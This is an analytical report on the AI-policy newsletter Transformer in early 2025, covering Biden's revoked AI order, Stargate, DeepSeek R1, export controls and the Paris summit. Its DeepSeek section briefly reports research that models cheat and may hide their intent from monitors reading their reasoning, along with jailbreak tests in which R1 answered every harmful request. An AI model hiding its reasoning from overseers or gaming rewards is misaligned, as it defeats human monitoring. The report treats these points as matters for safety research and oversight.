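# Transformer newsletter, January to March 2025: Biden's AI order revoked, DeepSeek and the Paris summit

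## The newsletter, and the executive order revoked on 20 January

Transformer is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence for people who make or influence AI policy. It shares its name with the neural-network design behind today's language models. Its editor, the London-based journalist Shakeel Hashim, also wrote most of it in early 2025. American AI policy changed direction in the first three months of that year. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January and that day revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety.

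Hashim published the first public issue of Transformer in mid-May 2024. In its launch statement, he wrote that he had privately sent a weekly summary for a year to hundreds of AI professionals, some of them powerful people in government, academia and non-profits. He promised policymakers a quick digest with a focus on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI from doing serious harm. He also said that AI was a very big deal and needed regulation, and that he would not hide his views for the sake of "objectivity".

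He listed his conflicts of interest too. After working at The Economist, he had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a philanthropic movement many of whose members think AI could cause human extinction. He had also advised AI safety organisations on their communications. At launch he was journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for reporters who cover AI. Tarbell's support kept the newsletter free, and part of Tarbell's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work and advocacy. Hashim said neither body had any control over what he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there".

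By spring 2025 Transformer had closer ties to Tarbell. On 2 April *Transformer seeks a managing editor* (Roush, 2025) advertised the post. In its own announcement, which also advertised for a reporter, Transformer described itself as "the resident publication of Tarbell", housed within the non-profit and financially supported by it. Transformer now names the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as its parent organisation and publisher, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as its main funder. Tarbell therefore became the parent between May 2024 and early April 2025, though Transformer gives no exact date. Later in 2025 Hashim hired a staff, and Transformer's announcement of the change called the earlier product a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter". The January to March issues date from that earlier period, and the opinions in them are Hashim's unless he quotes someone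 else.

### The issues of the quarter

Hashim sent an issue on eleven of the thirteen Fridays from 3 January to 28 March 2025. The first three titles below come from Transformer's *Weekly Briefing* archive page. The dates of the last two issues follow from the events they describe.

- 3 January: *Transformer Weekly — Jan 3*, a holiday round-up
- 10 January: *Scott Wiener gears up for round 2*, on a leaked draft of new chip export rules and a Californian AI bill
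- 17 January: *AI's big infrastructure week*
- 24 January: *Unravelling the Stargate spin*, on a data-centre project announced at the White House
- 31 January: no issue, because Hashim took the week off
- 7 February: *How to think about DeepSeek*, on the Chinese AI company, sent from Paris before the summit there
- 14 February: *The AI Security era has begun*, on the new name of Britain's AI institute
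- 21 February: no issue, for which Hashim apologised a week later
- 28 February: *Is AI progress slowing down?*, on OpenAI's GPT-4.5
- 7 March: *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?*, on a paper about deterrence between states
- 14 March: *What AI companies want from Trump*, on the companies' advice to the White House
- 21 March: *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*
- 28 March: *Google breaks its promises*, on a model released without a safety report, after which the newsletter stopped until late April

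The first gap coincided with the argument over DeepSeek, and the second with reports of deep cuts at the US AI Safety Institute.

An issue consists of dozens of short items, most of them a sentence with a link. It opens with "top stories", which are longer items on the few stories Hashim thinks matter most. "The discourse" quotes executives, politicians and researchers. The next sections are "policy" for governments, "influence" for lobbying and campaigns, "industry" for products and deals, and "moves" for people changing jobs. "Best of the rest" contains the remaining items, including a lot of new research.

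Most of the reporting comes from other outlets, and Hashim writes "reportedly" when they are his only source. He often adds his own verdict in the same line. On 7 March Transformer reported the French company Mistral's claim to have the world's best model for reading text from images, and added, "It isn't." On 10 January Transformer said the industry's main objection to the draft export rules "doesn't really make sense", and referred readers to a longer article for the reasons. Hashim also did some reporting himself. He asked the British technology department about its delayed AI bill, printed the answer in full and called it a "non-statement".

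This suits readers who already follow the subject and want to know what to click on. It is less useful to others, because an event that everyone in the field expected, such as the revocation of Biden's order, may get one line and no explanation.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but it also placed a direct duty on AI companies concerning "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were models that might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

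Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under it, the Commerce Department was to make developers of such models report their training plans and the security around them. Developers also had to report who held a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, and how the weights were protected. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

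Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. A model fell under the rule if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose linked machines, in one data centre, could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum and would take longer.

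When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also set no standard that models had to meet in testing, and it gave officials no power to stop a release because of a bad result. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing models, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI safety and security board. It also covered labelling AI-generated content, discrimination, workers, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI. The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Department of Commerce created inside NIST at about the same time to do much of the testing work the order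 had given the department.

### The revocation and its replacement

Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14148, which also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so few people in the field can have been surprised, and Hashim was not. Transformer covered the news on 24 January with one sentence in its policy section, well below a long analysis of the Stargate project: "As expected, Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order."

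The newsletter then summarised Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed the day before, in four bullet points. The order gave three presidential advisers, David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Michael Waltz, six months to produce an AI Action Plan. It also required a review of all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. It stated that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and it made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. OpenAI's policy chief Lehane (2025) later put that policy statement, without the word "AI", at the top of the company's advice to the White House.

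Hashim called the new order a "placeholder". That is fair for most of the order, which put no new duties on companies and left the substance to the plan. But the review put everything built on Biden's order in doubt at once, and Hashim quoted that clause without comment. He also did not say what Biden's order had required, so readers unfamiliar with it did not learn which requirements had been revoked.

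In its fact sheet on the new order, the White House argued that Biden's requirements burdened companies needlessly, stifled private innovation and threatened American technological leadership. The administration also charged that the provisions on discrimination and fairness in Biden's order were ideologically biased. Senator Ted Cruz made a blunter version of this charge in March, in a remark that Transformer printed, warning of governments using "so-called 'safety' standards to engage in rampant censorship". Vice-President JD Vance wrote on Twitter in February that the risks of AI were either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". Critics also objected on legal grounds that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, and that Biden had stretched it to collect information from software companies.

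The argument that the order burdened companies is weak for January 2025, when only a handful of very rich firms had to report and several of them were publishing safety tests anyway. It is stronger as an objection to where the rule was heading. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold catches more developers every year, and an office that collects test results may eventually ask for the power to act on them.

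The Financial Times's editorial board conceded in February that excessive regulation could strangle AI development, but called America's readiness to dismantle guardrails "a bold, potentially reckless, bet", in a passage Transformer quoted. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Biden's order as "directionally right" because it aimed to tackle major harms "rather than any harm you could think of". Transformer carried his remark on 28 March.

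On 14 February, while writing about Britain's institute, Hashim argued that combining AI ethics with AI safety had made progress on safety harder, because Republicans would block a whole package over one part they disliked. He did not mention Executive Order 14110, but it closely fits his description. The order covered both weapons risks and discrimination, and its revocation removed the provisions on both. His argument explains the politics of the repeal better than its content. If the Trump administration had objected only to the provisions on bias, it could have kept the reporting of dangerous capabilities, but it revoked the whole order.

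Six weeks later Hashim supplied a better argument against the repeal than any he had made in January. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many benchmarks the best model in the world at the time, without publishing a safety report. He complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and concluded that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly. He judged Google by its voluntary promises and did not mention Biden's order. If the order had still been in force and the model's training had passed its threshold, the Commerce Department would have had a claim to any red-team results, but the public would not. The order would therefore have met only part of his complaint.

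### What became of the AI Safety Institute

Fortune (2025) noted that the repeal "did not undo" the creation of US AISI. But the institute now depended on the goodwill of an administration that had just ordered a review of its predecessor's work. On 7 February Transformer reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's head, was out, again using the phrase "as expected", and that the administration had stopped the institute's staff from going to the Paris summit. The same issue reported two more encouraging signs. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, wanted the government to develop AI standards at NIST, and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte promised to reintroduce a bill that would give the institute a basis in law.

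A week later the institute chose Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, as its first authorised outside evaluator of models. Transformer told readers to take this as "very bullish for the future of US AISI". Hashim pointed out that Kratsios, who helped write Trump's AI policy, had been an executive at Scale, and argued that the company would be unlikely to sign if it thought Trump was about to dismantle the institute.

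The inference was reasonable but rather weakly supported. It depended on Scale knowing the administration's plans and standing to lose something by signing if the institute closed. Scale had reasons to sign regardless. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had just taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the government, among other things, to test frontier models, and official approval is useful to a company that sells testing services. Handing tests to a private firm would also suit a government that wanted a smaller institute.

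On 19 February, five days after the issue went out, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, put the number at 497. Fortune concluded that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for anyway". Transformer had no issue that Friday. Its 28 February issue quoted people who thought such cuts were a mistake, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said the institute helped companies work out how to test their systems for abilities relevant to bioweapons. Senate Republicans were divided. Todd Young stressed NIST's importance without attacking the cuts, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), while Cruz was not worried and expected every agency to shrink.

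On 4 March Axios (2025) reported that the institute had "so far been spared" the cuts, and credited resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the technical skill of the staff. Three days later Transformer reported a letter of protest from three members of the House, and noted that the layoffs did not "seem to have materialized as of yet". It also reported new limits that week on the firing powers of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body. Axios's explanation partly supports Hashim's reading of the Scale deal, since industry backing did help to protect the institute. But he had treated the deal as a clue to what the White House intended, and by Axios's account the protection came largely from outside the White House.

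Meanwhile, the Trump administration was undoing other parts of Biden's AI policy. Transformer reported on 14 March that the Department of Homeland Security had ended its AI safety and security board. A week later it relayed a Wired report that new NIST directives had dropped "AI safety" and "fairness" and made a priority of "reducing ideological bias", a phrase close to the wording of Executive Order 14179. In response, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, left the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside partners. Kratsios promised the Senate only to "assess the AISI" and find the best path for it.

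In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Transformer's 6 June issue, *The moratorium fight continues*, Hashim judged that the center would do much of the same work, including testing AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Its announced focus was "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Hashim also relayed the journalist Garrison Lovely's point that the announcement did not mention the risk of losing control of AI systems.

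CAISI went on testing models. The Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and that September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In January 2026 it asked for public comment on the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Trump did not dismantle the institution, so on that narrow point Hashim was right in February 2025 and Fortune was wrong. But "very bullish" was too strong for a body that lost its director, the word "safety" from its name, and its stated concern with loss of control. That concern was a large part of the reason a newsletter focused on AI safety would want an institute at all.

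## Stargate and DeepSeek: how secure was the American lead?

At the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

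### The money behind Stargate

Transformer led with Stargate on 24 January, and Hashim spent most of the item criticising the announcement. The plan included no government money, though Trump offered to help with the power supply. Most of it also predated the new administration. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thought all of the first $100 billion would go to one site in Abilene, Texas, where construction had begun in June 2024. Elon Musk had given up the site, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took it because Microsoft was adding computing capacity too slowly for OpenAI. Lazzaro (2025) had similarly written a day earlier, in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, that Stargate looked like old deals and loose plans put together to give Trump an early political win.

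OpenAI replied that a deal of this size "only came together following the election", because investors were enthusiastic about a Trump administration. Both accounts could be true, since the deal could have expanded plans for an existing site. But investor enthusiasm is an odd explanation, because the project still lacked most of its investors. Hashim quoted a person close to Stargate who told the Financial Times that "they don't have the money committed".

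According to figures Hashim took from The Information, a technology news site, named investors were to provide only $45 billion of Stargate's first $100 billion. OpenAI would put in $19 billion for a 40% stake, SoftBank another $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, $7 billion between them. The remaining $55 billion would come from "other investors and debt". The size of OpenAI's stake suggests that most of this would be debt. If $19 billion bought 40% of the company and the others paid the same price, all the shares together would cost about $47.5 billion, and Stargate would have to borrow the rest. Even the $45 billion was uncertain, because neither OpenAI nor SoftBank had its $19 billion in cash. Hashim expected SoftBank to sell part of its holding in the chip designer Arm.

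Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote that "they don't actually have the money". Hashim wrote that this was "seemingly" correct. He called the other $400 billion "more of a hope than a reality", but suspected that nobody would have trouble raising it if AI kept improving as planned.

### What OpenAI and its partners had built by late 2026

Musk was right about January 2025, and the joint company never recovered. By February 2026 it had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which cited a report by The Information. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. In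 April, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given up the joint venture in practice and now called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

The Abilene data centre was built, mostly with money borrowed by other companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center* reported that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl provided $11.6 billion in one round, bringing the total committed to the site to $15 billion, and that Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the campus through satellite images and company filings, estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle had confirmed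 in September that six were running. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis expected 1,800 megawatts at Abilene, more than twice what the campus has. OpenAI later dropped a planned expansion, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site. The $31.2 billion is not directly comparable with the original $100 billion, which SemiAnalysis believed included the cost of running the data centres as well as building them.

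Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from April, counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total. Only Abilene was operating, and the others were mostly under construction. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Securing capacity means signing contracts for it. The January 2025 announcement had set its target only in dollars, not in gigawatts.

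OpenAI made its largest commitment in August 2026, a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building. OpenAI (2026) put its share at about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The first 0.8 gigawatts should arrive in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly make up the difference, up to $105 billion. Hashim was half right about the fundraising, because the money came but OpenAI still needed a guarantee from a richer company nineteen months after the White House announcement.

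### R1 and the reading list

Stargate rested on the assumption that whoever has the most computing power will have the best AI. On 20 January, the day before Stargate was announced, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). R1 made many people doubt that assumption.

Transformer covered R1 on 24 January in a short entry in its industry section, calling it "an open-source reasoning model that performs very well at very low costs". The entry linked to two longer explanations and noted that the model was heavily censored. The same issue reported that R1 had scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a new set of very hard questions, the best result of any model tested. The coverage was accurate, but Hashim did not connect R1 with his top story. Investors soon made the connection, asking why anyone would need $500 billion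 of data centres if a Chinese company could make a model this good cheaply. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value.

Hashim was on holiday that week. On 7 February he wrote in Transformer that "much too much nonsense was written about DeepSeek" and offered a reading list instead of his own analysis. The list was well chosen, and much of it has held up better than the panic. But the pieces supported different policies, and he mostly left readers to choose between them.

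### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. Raschka points out in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the two have an identical architecture. R1 differs in its later training, which used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming task, and writes several attempts. A program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the model to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely.

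Models trained this way do not have to be shown how to reason. They "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and learn to break a problem into smaller calculations. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

Transformer raised an "underdiscussed" safety worry about this. If training rewards only the answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. A model might start reasoning in a shorthand that people can't read, and they would then lose one of their few ways of checking what it is doing. Hashim wrote that DeepSeek had given no thought to readability. That is truer of R1-Zero, an experimental version whose reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow, than of R1. DeepSeek started R1's training with readable examples and added a reward for keeping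 to one language.

Rewarding readable reasoning also carries a risk. On 14 March Transformer reported that OpenAI researchers could catch a model cheating by reading its reasoning, but that training the reasoning to meet set criteria could make the model hide its intent. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language is probably mild enough to be harmless, but a developer who rewarded reasoning for looking sensible might get readable text that reveals little about the model's intent.

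### Two figures for the cost

The most repeated number about DeepSeek was about $5.6 million. It is the cost of the final training run of V3, and DeepSeek worked it out by multiplying hours of chip use by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

That is roughly 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

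An analysis on Hashim's reading list estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, plus $944 million on operating them. The server figure covers all the company's machines, whatever it used them for, so it and the $5.5 million training cost could both be right. It is a mistake, though, to compare that training cost with an American company's total spending. Xiong's *Breaking the Quadratic Curse* still did this at the end of 2025, when it contrasted the $5.5 million with the "massive computational resources" of American competitors. Another writer on the list concluded that DeepSeek's prices were "notably cheap but not super cheap" for what its models could do.

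### Safety tests

The same issue of Transformer reported that security researchers who tried to get R1 to answer harmful requests had a "100 percent attack success rate". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the ChinaTalk newsletter that a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other in Anthropic's bioweapons tests, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei's account is consistent with the security researchers' result.

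Refusals matter less for R1 than for a model like ChatGPT, because R1 is open-weight and anyone can download it and train them out. The important question for such a model is how much dangerous knowledge it has. Anthropic's test partly addressed this, because it looked for information that people could not easily find on Google or in textbooks.

### The diffusion rule and the argument over export controls

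Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a much broader set of export controls, the diffusion rule. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) had explained a draft some days earlier. The draft sorted countries into three tiers:

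- Tier 1, including Britain, Japan and most of the rest of Europe, faced no strict limits.
- Tier 2, which covered most of the world, including Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap on imported computing power. For 2025 the cap equalled about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country.
- Tier 3, including China and Russia, could not buy the most advanced chips at all.

Companies that met strict security standards could build bigger clusters in Tier 2, with the limit rising to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in early 2027. Officials intended even these clusters to stay about a year behind the world's largest. American companies that qualified had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The draft also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. According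 to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the final version's rules on weights were less burdensome than the leaks had suggested.

Chip companies objected that the caps would drive other countries to Chinese suppliers. Hashim answered that Chinese chips were much worse than American ones, that none of the 50 leading AI clusters used them, and that Huawei could not make enough even for China, though he conceded that this could change. His answer was good for 2025 but weaker as a defense of caps set as far ahead as 2027.

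R1 exposed a different weakness in the draft, which treated 10²⁶ training operations as the point where models become a serious security concern. The draft also exempted open-weight models, partly because the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones. A week after its publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was close to the best American ones on some tests. R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

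Some people therefore concluded that export controls had failed. The best version of this argument is that scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient. Transformer quoted Carter Price and Brien Alkire of the RAND research institute in March, who wrote that the chip restrictions "pushed Chinese firms to focus on optimizing performance". The controls also had gaps. American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through Singapore, and the Wall Street Journal found Chinese companies buying Nvidia's newest servers. A ChinaTalk contributor, quoted in Transformer on 7 March, said that China could still legally buy the H20, a chip well suited to running models once they are trained.

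Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two analysts on the reading list, replied that the controls "haven't had time to bite yet". A company trains today's model on chips it bought a year or two ago. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits and could sell to China until the rules tightened in October 2023. According to another passage on the list, efficiency helps everyone, because a method that lets a small company match an existing model also lets a company with a bigger cluster build a stronger one. This is the best answer to the investors of 27 January, because it means R1 made large data centres more useful. The argument about delay is harder to assess, because its supporters can dismiss any Chinese success as too early to count unless they say when the controls should start to have an effect.

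Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer accepted that the United States should do everything it could to stay ahead, but they also wanted the country to prepare for a world in which China had very powerful AI too. They proposed "limited, carefully scoped, and security-conscious exchanges" with Chinese experts on keeping humans in control. There was some basis for such talks, because DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had recently signed domestic safety commitments much like the ones companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

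Amodei doubted that talks would achieve much. He argued that a law could bind all the American companies but not both the United States and China. He wanted export controls to create "a margin between us and China", which would leave time to deal with the dangers of America's own systems, and he admitted that the plan "may be futile". Hashim recommended the interview but wrote, "I don't agree with a lot of what he said". He did not say which parts, which is a pity because Amodei's plan was the most developed on the list and people read Transformer partly for Hashim's judgement.

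### How far behind was DeepSeek?

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, provided the first good measurement. On 7 March Transformer reported METR's estimate that R1 was about six months behind the leading American companies on agentic software tasks, which require a model to write and run code over many steps. R1 performed about as well as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and was only a small improvement on V3. This result is less impressive than R1's score on Humanity's Last Exam, possibly because DeepSeek had trained R1 by rewarding it for answering self-contained questions, like those in an exam.

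If DeepSeek was six months behind, as METR estimated, it had not caught up. Six months is also rather short for Amodei's plan, which needs enough time to solve hard safety problems before a rival catches up. METR's estimate fits Sheehan and Singer's position best, but it can't show whether the controls worked, because American companies also had more money and had started earlier.

Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese company Monica, appeared in early March, and many people called it a "second DeepSeek moment". On 14 March Transformer called this "obviously, nonsense". Hashim thought Manus was a slightly better version of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and noted that it ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. He was right, and the reliance on Claude is the stronger reason. A Chinese product that depends on an American model shows skill in making products but is poor evidence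 that China is catching up in the models themselves.

The gap did not close over the following year. In its report on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that closed models were improving faster than open ones, and Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* concluded that the gap between them was growing. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in 2026, the best Chinese models were still cheap and still months behind the best American ones. Willison described V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

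Heim and Huang's prediction was never properly tested, because the government kept changing the controls. In March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to run the export control agency, told senators he was "not sure" the diffusion rule was the right solution. In May the administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. By December the White House was reportedly considering sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly moved some training to Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips, a workaround that the rule's Tier 2 caps would have made harder. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains the tiers.

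Hashim returned to the subject that month in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. He called V3.2 "genuinely impressive", but found no mention of safety testing in the document DeepSeek published with it. He thought the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but he worried that a later one might be dangerous and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If DeepSeek had skipped the tests, he wrote, that was "extremely irresponsible".

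Hashim concluded that DeepSeek's behaviour strengthened the case for chip controls, because if China could not be trusted, the United States should try to stop its AI development "altogether". He also concluded that it made international safety agreements more urgent. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and he did not explain why China would sign an agreement with a country that was trying to shut down its AI industry.

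## The safety report and the Paris summit

Governments had been discussing international cooperation on AI safety at a series of summits since 2023. Britain hosted the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where participating countries declared that AI posed significant risks, including deliberate misuse and systems that people could not control. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks setting out how they would test their models for dangerous abilities and what they would do if they found them. Governments there agreed to identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. France and India co-chaired that summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

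### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments had also agreed to support a scientific report, loosely modelled on the UN climate panel's assessments. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, as Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) announced. Mila is a research institute in Quebec, and its founder, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, chaired the work. He led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 governments. The United States and China each had a member on the panel. Britain's AI Safety Institute helped run the secretariat, but the experts had full control of the content. They recommended no policies.

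The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the spread of AI through society rather than from any single model. Harms such as scams, fake sexual images, biased answers and breaches of privacy were already well documented, while evidence on others was only starting to arrive. In experiments on planning how to produce biological weapons, one AI system sometimes outperformed human experts with internet access, and its developer raised its own rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

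The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the damage could be so great. This left policymakers with what the experts called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that prove useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

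The writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that he and other experts had until recently thought one of these results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. He also mentioned DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the cost of such reasoning would fall.

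Transformer did not publish in the week all this came out, and its issues of 7 and 14 February did not mention the report. Hashim commented on the report only once in February, in an essay about the summit. He got the report's name slightly wrong and complained that the organisers had snubbed it, writing that it was "quite literally pushed into a back room", but he did not describe its contents. On 21 March Transformer printed the report's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, but only within a quotation from a Californian policy paper.

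The holiday explains why Transformer missed the launch, but not why it stayed silent afterwards. That was a real lapse for a newsletter that offered policymakers a digest on AI safety. It covered later editions much better. It ran an opinion piece by the authors when they published an update in October 2025, and *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) is an interview with the chair about the second annual report.

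### The leaked statement

Transformer published its main piece of original reporting that quarter, *Leaked*, in the week before the summit. Several sources had given Transformer a draft, dated 30 January, of the statement countries were due to sign in Paris. *Leaked* printed the full draft with critical comments from experts.

The draft had six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs, environmental sustainability and avoiding "market concentration". It announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would support shared data, computing power and training. It welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The word "safe" appeared in lists of desirable qualities such as "ethical" and "trustworthy". One short paragraph dealt with safety more directly, praising the Bletchley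 and Seoul summits, noting the voluntary commitments made there, and promising further work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity".

Transformer compared the draft with what governments had already agreed. The Bletchley declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but the draft did not. The governments at Seoul had wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris, but the draft had neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. This comparison was the best part of the article, because it judged governments by their own promises rather than by Hashim's wishes. The article should also have noted that the draft looked forward to a scientific panel the UN was planning but did not mention Bengio's report, published a day before the date on the draft.

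Most of the people Transformer quoted were scathing about the draft. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, said it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it a "wasted opportunity", and an AI governance expert who did not want to be named found it "inexcusably derelict". None of them defended the whole text, but Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thought the public-interest platform "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward". He also wanted stronger international action. The French government did not reply to Transformer's request for comment.

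In the same article, Transformer doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Bradley added that if the Americans refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too. Neither the US nor Britain signed the text.

### Was the final text identical, and who signed it?

The French president's press office issued the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February. The published version replaced the leaked draft's "XX countries" with "over 100 countries", numbered the paragraphs, and added three footnotes and a list of signatories. One footnote restricted the statement to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits, and another named the nine countries that had founded the public-interest platform. The wording is otherwise the same, and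 Hashim later wrote that it was "identical to the leaked draft".

The text had changed between the leak and the final version, however. In a copy that the Council of the European Union (2025) sent to national delegations on 7 February, one sentence described work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final version went back to the leaked wording, which merely took note of discussions elsewhere. A group of 29 states, companies and other organisations, which had met for seven months, produced the mapping. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the mapping separately in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

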